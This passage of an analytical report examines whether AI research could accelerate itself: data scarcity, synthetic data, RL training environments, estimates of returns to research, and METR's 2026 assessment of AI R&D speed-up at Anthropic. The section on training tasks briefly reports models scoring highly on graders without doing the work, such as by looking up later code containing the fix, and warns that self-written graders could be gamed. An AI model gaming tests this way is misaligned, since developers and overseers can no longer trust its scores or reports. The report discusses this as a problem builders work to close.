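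A trial like this would need many teams, since a single lucky idea could outweigh the effect of the budget. It would also have to test whether improvements found on small budgets still worked in large models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that this requires a frontier-scale training run, which very few organizations can carry out.

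## Whether scarce data slows progress

A full-scale training run needs data as well as chips, and the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly than the supply of chips. Developers can reuse old text, have AI write more, or train models on tasks instead. If those methods fall short, a shortage of data could hold back better models long before AI researchers run out of ideas.

### How much text a training run needs

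Combining the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter with 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6)

A hundred times as much compute therefore requires ten times as much text and a model ten times as large. A training run the size of Grok 4's (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) would need about 41 trillion tokens if all its compute went into learning to predict text.

If training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, the need for text will double about every ten months. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put the growth of web text at 3 percent a year. At that rate, the supply takes 23 years to double.

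### The stock of human text

The best-known forecast of when text would run out comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?* They estimated that the web pages search engines can find hold about 510 trillion tokens, though the figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They kept only 10 to 40 percent of this, because models learn better without the rest, and multiplied the remainder by 3 to 5, because models can benefit from training on the same text more than once. This gave the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens. They expected a single training run to use the entire stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

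Villalobos and colleagues calculated that such a run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. At 5-fold growth a year from July 2025, training runs would reach that size in mid-2028, or later if growth has slowed since Grok 4. The text could run out sooner, because developers often train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends to make it cheaper to run. If they use five times as many tokens per parameter, they will use up the stock of text at about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, only 12 times Grok 4's compute.

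Good text is already scarce enough to change what developers do. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), developers now widely repeat training data. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese news report from July 2026, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies. The shortage is worse in some languages. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

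Other sources of human-written text wouldn't help for long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social networks hold a few times as much text as the open web, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write more would be prohibitively expensive. Ten million full-time typists could produce about 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

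### Reusing the same text

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured how much models gain from reading the same text again. It trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the same data and compared them with models that saw only new text. A second pass was worth 87 to 102 percent as much as new text. Near the Chinchilla ratio, the average value of the repeated text fell to half that of new text after about five passes. At that rate, five passes over a trillion tokens would be worth about as much as one pass over three trillion.

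The harm from repetition grew roughly in proportion to

extra passes × parameters ÷ unique tokens

A large model trained on little text can memorize it instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. In a separate set of runs, Chai and Xiong kept the amount of text fixed and found that the best number of passes through it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. They also predicted that, with a fixed amount of text, extra compute would eventually make the model worse, whether developers used it for a larger model or for more passes.

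Training on the same text five times still delays the data shortage by some time. If a developer does this and makes the model five times as large, it can use 25 times as much compute, which is two years' growth at 5-fold a year. But the 2028 forecast already includes this delay, since Villalobos and colleagues counted repeated text as part of the stock. Chai and Xiong's result is at the low end of the range used in the forecast.

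Developers can get more out of limited data by changing how the model learns. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that the best weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero and makes memorizing harder, was up to 30 times the usual value. They also trained several models on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. They estimated that with unlimited compute, the two techniques together would match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less data. A single small model trained to imitate eight others kept 83 percent of the benefit of ensembling, so the final model doesn't need much compute to run.

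Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency after a few weeks of work. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would learn from a billion. A later method, described in *q0* (2026), needed 56 passes to match a strong ensemble's result after 256.

These methods use a lot of compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model for a billion tokens would have 50 million parameters and take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. A single pass of Q Labs' ensemble over its much smaller dataset takes 36 times as much compute. That may be worthwhile for a company whose supply of chips is growing faster than its supply of data, but much less so for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips.

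All these experiments were also tiny. Kim and colleagues used about 200,000 times less text than a training run of Grok 4's size would need. They extrapolate that the gains will persist with more data, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

### Text written by AI

AI can produce text in almost any quantity. By 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But most of this text repeats what the models learned from people, so it adds much less information than the same amount of new human writing.

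In a follow-up experiment, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each of 164,000 web documents as an encyclopedia article 32 times. Training on these rewrites and the originals together helped as much as having 1.48 times as much real text. The rewrites contained about 18 times as many tokens as the originals, so each rewritten token helped less than 3 percent as much as a new real one. The benefit also seemed to level off at 32 versions. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next, instead of rewriting it, raised the gain to 1.8 times and showed less sign of leveling off.

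The model that wrote the new text, Llama 3.1 8B, was trained on far more than 200 million tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from distillation, though the researchers argue that this isn't the whole explanation. A frontier lab has no model trained on much more data than its own to distill from, so the result may not carry over to it.

Training on AI-written text can also make a model worse. Suppose one document in a thousand covers some rare subject, and a model that reproduces human writing perfectly produces a thousand documents. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them covers the subject. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents could never learn it, and each further generation would lose more. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in *Nature* in 2024. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) connects it to a Pew Research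 Center finding that more than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship.

That makes newer web pages a riskier source of training text, but it doesn't show that synthetic data must fail. Collapse is worst when successive generations of models learn only from unfiltered AI text. Developers can keep the older human text in the mix and discard bad output. Where a computer can check answers, they can keep only the correct ones, and the check adds information the model lacked. Villalobos and colleagues pointed to AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems using only synthetic data.

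### From text to tasks

Reinforcement learning uses such checks directly, so good tasks are the scarce material rather than text. Developers place the tasks in an environment, such as a copy of a code repository or an imitation of Excel, where the model can act and see the results. A grader, usually automated, scores each attempt.

Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter around the start of 2026, interviewed 18 people who build or use such environments. They gave rough prices:

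| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | up to about $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |

AI companies build some environments themselves and buy others from specialist startups or from firms such as Surge AI and Mercor, which used to sell mainly human-labeled data. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites. Investors are funding more suppliers, including Bespoke Labs, which raised $40 million in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*), and Plato, which simulates whole jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

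In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year. That is about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending on research and training compute in 2025, so environments have become a serious expense.

Cheap tasks can waste more money in compute than they save. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, and costs $15 per million tokens to run. The compute for each task then costs $480, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five training runs. A developer who spends that much on compute shouldn't accept a bad task to save a few hundred dollars. The three work at Mechanize, which sells such tasks, so they have an interest in high prices. Redwood Research guesses a lower compute cost of $10 to $1,000 per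 task.

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried more about quality than about money. Models find ways to get a high score without doing the work. In one coding test, a model could look up later versions of the program that already contained the fix. Builders need many rounds of corrections to close such loopholes. They also have trouble supervising many contractors, some of whom may be using language models to write the tasks.

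Training tasks also stop being useful as a model improves, because it can't learn from a task it always gets right. Developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time. Each more capable model therefore needs harder tasks, which usually take more expertise to write and grade.

### Whether AI can build its own tasks

Making a problem is sometimes much easier than solving it. For example, a program can pick ten numbers from a long list and add them up, and the puzzle is to find numbers from the list that give that total. Finding an answer can take an enormous search, even though checking one is quick. A model can write endless puzzles like this, including ones it can't yet solve.

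A million similar puzzles teach only a narrow skill. Erdil and colleagues expected laboratories to move away from automatically generated tasks because these tasks are less varied and give weaker feedback. Realistic tasks are harder to generate automatically. One researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to produce a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.

A model that writes its own graders could learn to pass flawed ones. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that existing systems improve against a fixed test they don't control, and that there is little public evidence of systems making their own tests stricter without learning to game them.

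Ho suggests that better environments alone might be enough to drive a software intelligence explosion, though he doesn't know how likely this is. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) agrees that progress could accelerate if AI systems generate their own training tasks, but expects the effect to build gradually. AI will help people make mediocre environments before it can make good ones alone, so there may be no sudden threshold. Better environments also contributed to progress in 2024 and 2025, so further improvements might only continue the trend.

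The essay guessed that AI could build high-quality environments mostly by itself once it could reliably do tasks that take a person 24 hours, perhaps around 2028. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic, so that date may be too late. But the argument for a gradual build-up doesn't depend on the date and is more convincing than the forecast.

### Feedback on research judgment

A grader can check within minutes whether a program passes its tests. Finding out whether a research direction was a good choice takes much longer, and choosing research directions well is the skill a laboratory would most need to automate.

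In an experiment reported by Turing Post, AI agents had to improve other models by training them. Across 1,338 attempts, they completed 5,111 training runs and raised the average benchmark score from 10.4 to 23 percent. They prepared data and repaired failed runs without help. But they usually chose a training method at the start and then made small adjustments, trying a different strategy in only about 2 percent of cases.

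Laboratories could use reinforcement learning to teach models better strategy, but the feedback would be expensive. If each attempt at a research task needed 100 H100s for a week, 64 attempts at one task would take about 1.1 million chip-hours, or around $2 million at Grok 4's cost per chip-hour. That is more than 4,000 times the $480 that Erdil and colleagues estimated for an ordinary task. The most realistic feedback is even scarcer, because a laboratory that trains a leading model every three months learns only four times a year whether its decisions worked at full scale.

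Laboratories can spend less by using small training runs as tasks, and Barber and Denain note that the NanoGPT speedrun already serves as an environment. Laboratories could also ask a model to predict the results of experiments they have already run. Both methods would probably teach the model some judgment, but neither would test whether its own ideas work in large models.

### Shortage or removable waste

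A shortage of human text is unlikely to stop a takeoff that begins on existing chips. A training run of Grok 4's size needs 41 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the effective stock of human text. A lab using the same methods can't train on much more text than that without more chips.

Software progress could still create a shortage of text. If a laboratory made three years' progress, about a thousandfold increase in effective compute, entirely by doing the same calculations more efficiently, it would want about 32 (√1,000) times as much text. This would be 1,300 trillion tokens, more than four times the effective stock. If its models learned more from each token instead, it might need no extra text. So a very fast takeoff would probably have to include large gains in data efficiency.

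The evidence that current methods waste data is fairly strong. People learn from vastly less text than models do, and the gains at Q Labs came within weeks. Until recently developers had little reason to use data efficiently, because new text was nearly free. That would explain why the usual weight decay is so far from the best setting for scarce data. A fivefold or tenfold gain would cover the shortage in this example if it held at full scale, though the laboratory would have to use some of its compute gains to get it.

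Better data efficiency would help even more with research judgment. Human researchers need far fewer than thousands of finished projects to learn to choose good ones. An AI that learned as much from each result as they do wouldn't need 64 attempts at a $2 million task, and it could pass on what it learned to every copy of itself.

AI researchers might not need good judgment to start looking for such a method. Q Labs' problem has a fixed dataset and a score that a computer can calculate, so agents could test thousands of variations on small models. They would still need large training runs to find out which gains hold at larger scale.

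## Whether each improvement pays for the next

Automated researchers that tried thousands of variations would find the easiest improvements first. Early training datasets contained a lot of duplicated web text, and models improved when developers removed it, but a laboratory can gain from that only once. The same is true of the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data. In the simplest model, if r, the returns to software research, is above 1, each improvement speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one.

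### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, r is 2 if efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years.

Nobody records research effort directly, so in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published in each field as a substitute. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure how research turns into progress, covers several other kinds of software.

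| Field | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1 to 3.2 |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | |

The first two ranges are 90 percent intervals and the third is a 95 percent interval.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring effort by OpenAI's staff and compute spending since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute spending about 3.7-fold. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research costs, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, so r is just below 1.

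The chess estimate is also below 1. It has the best data behind it because the ratings of the chess program Stockfish show how progress changed over time, while for language models researchers have only an average rate and have to assume it was constant. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that dividing one growth rate by another probably overstates the returns in chess substantially.

Part of the uncertainty is about whose research to count. The transformer uses residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves that work out. Counting only OpenAI's staff omits all research done elsewhere, and if that research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, total effort doubled fewer times for the same progress, so the true r is higher than the staff count implies.

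The formula may also be wrong for this purpose. The economist Charles Jones designed it in 1995 for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their output grow by a few percent a year. Even for that use, *Estimating Idea Production* found remarkably weak evidence that the usual measure of American research affected productivity. Ho and Whitfill point out that the formula also puts no firm limit on how much research can happen at once, which implies that enough researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

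Eth and Davidson adjusted the estimates by judgment. They thought counting later stages of training might double r, and counting new abilities as well as lower costs might double it again, which gave a range of 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2, because researchers' compute had grown every year and they may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale. The final range is centered on 1 in proportional terms, so it doesn't favor either outcome.

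Others who used this evidence were also cautious. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 but allows for about tenfold uncertainty in one of the two numbers used to calculate it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence inconclusive but recommends preparing for returns high enough to make growth accelerate.

### Ho's two corrections

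Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks the language-model estimates contain two large errors, one that makes r too low and one that makes it too high. First, they assume that software becomes about 3 times as efficient each year, while Ho's best guess is now 10. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6, so the same research effort would have produced twice as many doublings, and r would be about twice as high. The estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute would rise from just below 1 to about 2. But Ho isn't sure that progress was this fast before developers began to rely heavily on later stages of training. If it sped up only recently, applying the new rate to earlier years would make r too high.

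The second error is to credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would not get those gains, so its r would be lower.

How much lower r is depends on which improvements we count. In Tillman's calculation, holding training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP roughly halved the rate of progress, which would almost exactly cancel the first correction. Excluding every scale-dependent improvement leaves only 2.6-fold of the 6,930-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reported for 2012 to 2023, or about 9 percent a year, and cuts r to about a ninth of its value. This method is too strict, because it excludes the transformer, which researchers did have to invent.

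### Why one number may not be enough

Using a single r assumes that all research is interchangeable. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that, under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

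The model starts from Jones's formula, the "law of motion" for technology:

growth rate of technology = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level of AI technology, R is the amount of research under way, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as much research to double the pace of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises, which makes the same amount of research produce slower growth.

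Better technology feeds back into R in two ways. Each 1 percent rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by about μ percent, and raises AI's output per unit of compute on the other tasks by about η percent. Tadepalli calls the first effect capability and the second efficiency, and derives a return for each:

efficiency returns = λη ÷ β

capability returns = λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β)

Here σ measures how far extra work on one research task can make up for too little work on another. Both returns must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating, because the lower one eventually determines the overall speed.

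If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people end up taking nearly all the time. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks and σ is 0, even unlimited AI labor makes research only 10 times as fast, the same limit as in Amdahl's law. At Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times, but progress still stalls there unless AI learns to do more of the tasks.

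If capability alone improves quickly, the laboratory runs short of AI labor instead. Suppose its chips can do the work of 1,000 researchers. When AI goes from doing 90 percent of the tasks to doing 99 percent, the chips still do the same amount of work, spread over more tasks. This helps at first because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. But the laboratory can never do more research than its people and 1,000 automated researchers could do together. With the workforce fixed, progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

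### Tadepalli's estimates

For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in efficiency by the growth in research staff. Headcount at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The weighted average of four efficiency measures gives returns of 1.07. Used separately, the measures give very different answers:

| Measure of efficiency progress | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
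|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent training improvements | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| Computer vision | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Language-model pretraining | 2.7 | 1.15 |
| Cost of a fixed score on GPQA Diamond | 3.2 | 1.36 |
| Tadepalli's weighted average | 2.5 | 1.07 |
| Ho's best guess for all training | 10 | 2.7 |

The last row shows what would follow if Ho's rate for training also held for the cost of running AI researchers, as this condition requires. It is not one of the four measures.

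The choice of research input matters as much. If experiment compute counts as an input, research effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year and the returns fall to 0.80. If the input is instead research and engineering staff across the whole sector, it has grown by only about 23 percent a year, and the returns would rise above 4.

No public list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. The length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. If AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

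The 60 percent figure comes from a curve fitted to 15 tasks that took people between four and 18.5 hours. A curve fitted to every task over one hour gives about 30 percent, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 instead would lower them to nearly the same level. Both changes together would lower them to about 0.5, so the estimate of 3.45 is less secure than its distance from 1 suggests.

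To account for such uncertainties, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random 200,000 times. In 95 percent of draws, efficiency returns were between 0.45 and 2.52, and capability returns were between 0.60 and 8.22.

| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 percent reflects the inputs Tadepalli chose, and Tadepalli says it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more useful result is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. Learning all five other inputs, of which growth in research effort is the most important, would remove only 24 percent. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with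 the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

### How much crossing 1 changes

An "explosion" in this sense may be slow. In the simplest model, an r of 1.07 makes each doubling of efficiency only about 4 percent shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about four years, compared with five years when r is 1. When r is 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's range for efficiency, ten doublings take about a year and a half.

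When r is close to 1, the initial speed matters more than the exact value of r. If automation cuts the first doubling to eleven days, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, ten doublings take about three months if r is 1.07 and less than four months if r is 1. Progress would be extremely fast either way, as long as training time and other limits didn't slow it.

Tadepalli's model doesn't include those limits. It covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, and leaves out training and experiment compute. Adding them could easily reverse the result. Counting experiment compute as an input lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80. If experiment compute then stays fixed with two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill assume, the effective returns fall to about 0.27.

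Another omission instead biases the model against a fast takeoff. An AI with better research judgment than any human counts only as more efficient at a task it could already do, so the model can't produce an explosion driven by superhuman judgment. The model also never reaches full automation, which is where most forecasts of a fast takeoff begin.

### What AI contributes before full automation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tests whether the self-improvement loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the research. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Multiplying training efficiency by 2.7 raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. If the returns to research are about 1, each extra point has to make research at least 15 percent more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

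Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents came out. By this estimate, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times. The gain per point also seems to be rising.

Even this result depends on the disputed rate of software progress. The estimate that returns are 1 is based on software efficiency and research effort both growing 3-fold a year. If efficiency grows 10-fold while effort still grows 3-fold, returns are about 2.1 and the requirement falls to about 7 percent per point. At the reported 9 percent, the loop would then already sustain itself. The productivity figures are also rough, because they come largely from engineers' reports about their own work.

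### Fruit at different heights

A rising average gain could still hide a limit on what AI can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach the whole tree, slowly. AI agents pick faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. If agents can reach a share h of the apples, the share left on the tree is

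h × e^(−(P + Q)) + (1 − h) × e^(−P)

where P is the amount of picking people have done and Q is the amount agents have done. Agents' work affects only the first term, so no amount of it can bring the total below the second.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, people have already picked half of them at every height, and agents can reach the lowest 40 percent of the tree. The agents pick the 20 apples left there. The other 30 are too high, so running the agents again achieves nothing. A better model that reaches 60 percent of the way up can pick another 10. Each generation of AI therefore brings a burst of progress that soon ends, instead of a permanent increase in speed. Progress might still look smooth in practice, because companies release models often and people's discoveries give agents new things to improve.

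Evidence from early 2026 is consistent with this. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch agent tried about 700 changes to a small language model in two days and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Most were small adjustments, such as better optimizer settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two improvements credited to AI saved about 1 percent each, while the human-invented Muon optimizer had saved 21 percent.

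Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's contribution is worth between a week and a month of professional work. A second agent adds less, because it finds mostly the same improvements. But these examples are from the spring, before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, so agents can probably achieve more now. The model allows for that but doesn't predict the limit of what they can achieve.

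In the version of the model where AI improves itself, the apples that agents pick make the next generation taller. Growth sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the agents' current reach. Suppose a generation reaches 10 centimeters higher than the last. If the apples in those 10 centimeters make the next generation 12 centimeters taller, growth speeds up, and if they add only 8 centimeters, it slows down.

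Cunningham and Shetty's formula for self-sustaining growth counts every improvement that comes within reach as agents become more capable, including those people have already made, which can't make agents any better. Until agents surpass the best human researchers, self-sustaining growth is therefore harder to achieve than the formula implies. Nobody has yet made the improvements that are beyond human reach, so agents that passed that level might find many of them, and progress could speed up at that point even if it had been slowing.

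Tadepalli's estimate assumes that each doubling of the time horizon makes the same fraction of the remaining work feasible. Cunningham and Shetty don't assume a fixed pattern and suspect that it differs between areas of research. They think better prompts and scaffolding are easier to find, because agents can test them with few resources. Pretraining improvements are harder to find because it takes many resources to test whether an idea works at scale. Self-improvement could therefore start quickly with better scaffolding, then stall once most of the remaining gains are in pretraining.

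## What happened inside AI laboratories in 2026

Only the laboratories can see which parts of AI research their models already speed up. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out, with access to internal data that METR called unprecedented. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

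Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the project. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work.

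Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would be especially useful for studying takeoff.

The remaining evidence is mainly a benchmark trend. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged the figure to be "around twice" but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

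Including other developers' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first would undermine the 1.9 estimate, and the public data isn't enough to determine which is right.

AECI rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling its speed implies a much larger increase in the growth of effective compute. The new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15. On Epoch AI's index, 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute. If AECI has the same scale, effective compute grew about 10-fold a year under the old trend and more than 80-fold under the new one.

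METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

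Part of the rise may be a single jump. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, replotted METR's graph and found that the points also fit a sudden improvement when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that Mythos Preview was unusually large for its time. If so, progress might slow again once training compute returned to its trend. METR's finding about training compute counts against that explanation, though outsiders cannot verify the finding.

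Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the newest unreleased models rule out a one-time jump in progress, because they continue the steeper trend. From the public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos was a one-off. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

### Cotra's inference about researchers

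Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

The first step is to estimate how much software progress sped up. Overall progress comes from software and training compute, and only software sped up. If each used to contribute half, then doubling the overall pace requires software to contribute 1.5 times the old overall pace, which is three times its old contribution. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how large the acceleration is and how much of it AI caused.

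If labor and experiment compute matter equally to software progress, and compute stays on its old path, progress rises only with the square root of labor. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast then takes a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times. The answer is sensitive to how much labor matters, the exponent in Greenblatt's equation:

| Exponent on labor | Labor uplift for software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
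|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose a normal year of software progress doubles the labor needed for the next improvement. After six months at 2.5 times the usual speed, the laboratory is nine months further along than it would have been and needs about 1.7 times as much labor to keep up the pace. An uplift of 6.3 would therefore have to grow to about 10.5. Cotra's estimate for the present is about 10, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

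Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a time warp in which Anthropic's staff get ten days to think, write and talk for every day that passes outside. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this by hiring, however much it spent.

### Direct evidence of labor uplift

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from their internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of 10. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial from early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. They had little experience with AI tools then, so Anthropic's staff may judge better.

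Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a staff survey. In its review that May, METR (2026) said the results were little help in judging the risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In a separate survey in March, Anthropic's median respondent reported four times the output with AI. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, thought it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every technical employee work four times as fast.

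Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI wrote much of it, but adds that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this increase meant for research as a whole.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest formula,

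labor uplift = (growth in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The uplift stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If extra code is a poor substitute, people would have moved their time to other tasks, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive for total code to rise 8-fold. If it's a good substitute, people would have moved towards coding, and a smaller gain per hour explains the same total.

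The quality of the code matters more. AI may help most with low-stakes programs, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's range to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers' code was perhaps 1.8 times as long when they could use AI (the plausible range is 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing 8 by 1.8 and allowing for low-stakes code lowers the uplift to about 2. Some of the new programs are also barely useful. For example, people at METR now build interactive diagrams of a project's tasks because it takes only a few minutes, but nobody would have bothered to write one by hand.

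Kwa's central estimate, which covers only the effect of coding agents, was still about 2.5. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives with choosing experiments or interpreting results. If AI made that work even 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

With Greenblatt's exponents, an uplift of 2.8 makes research overall about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to what METR found in the autumn, but far below Cotra's tenfold labor uplift. The models improved after the second quarter. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 did as well after 4.4 hours of active work as those with Opus 4.6 did after eight, a speed-up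 of 1.8.

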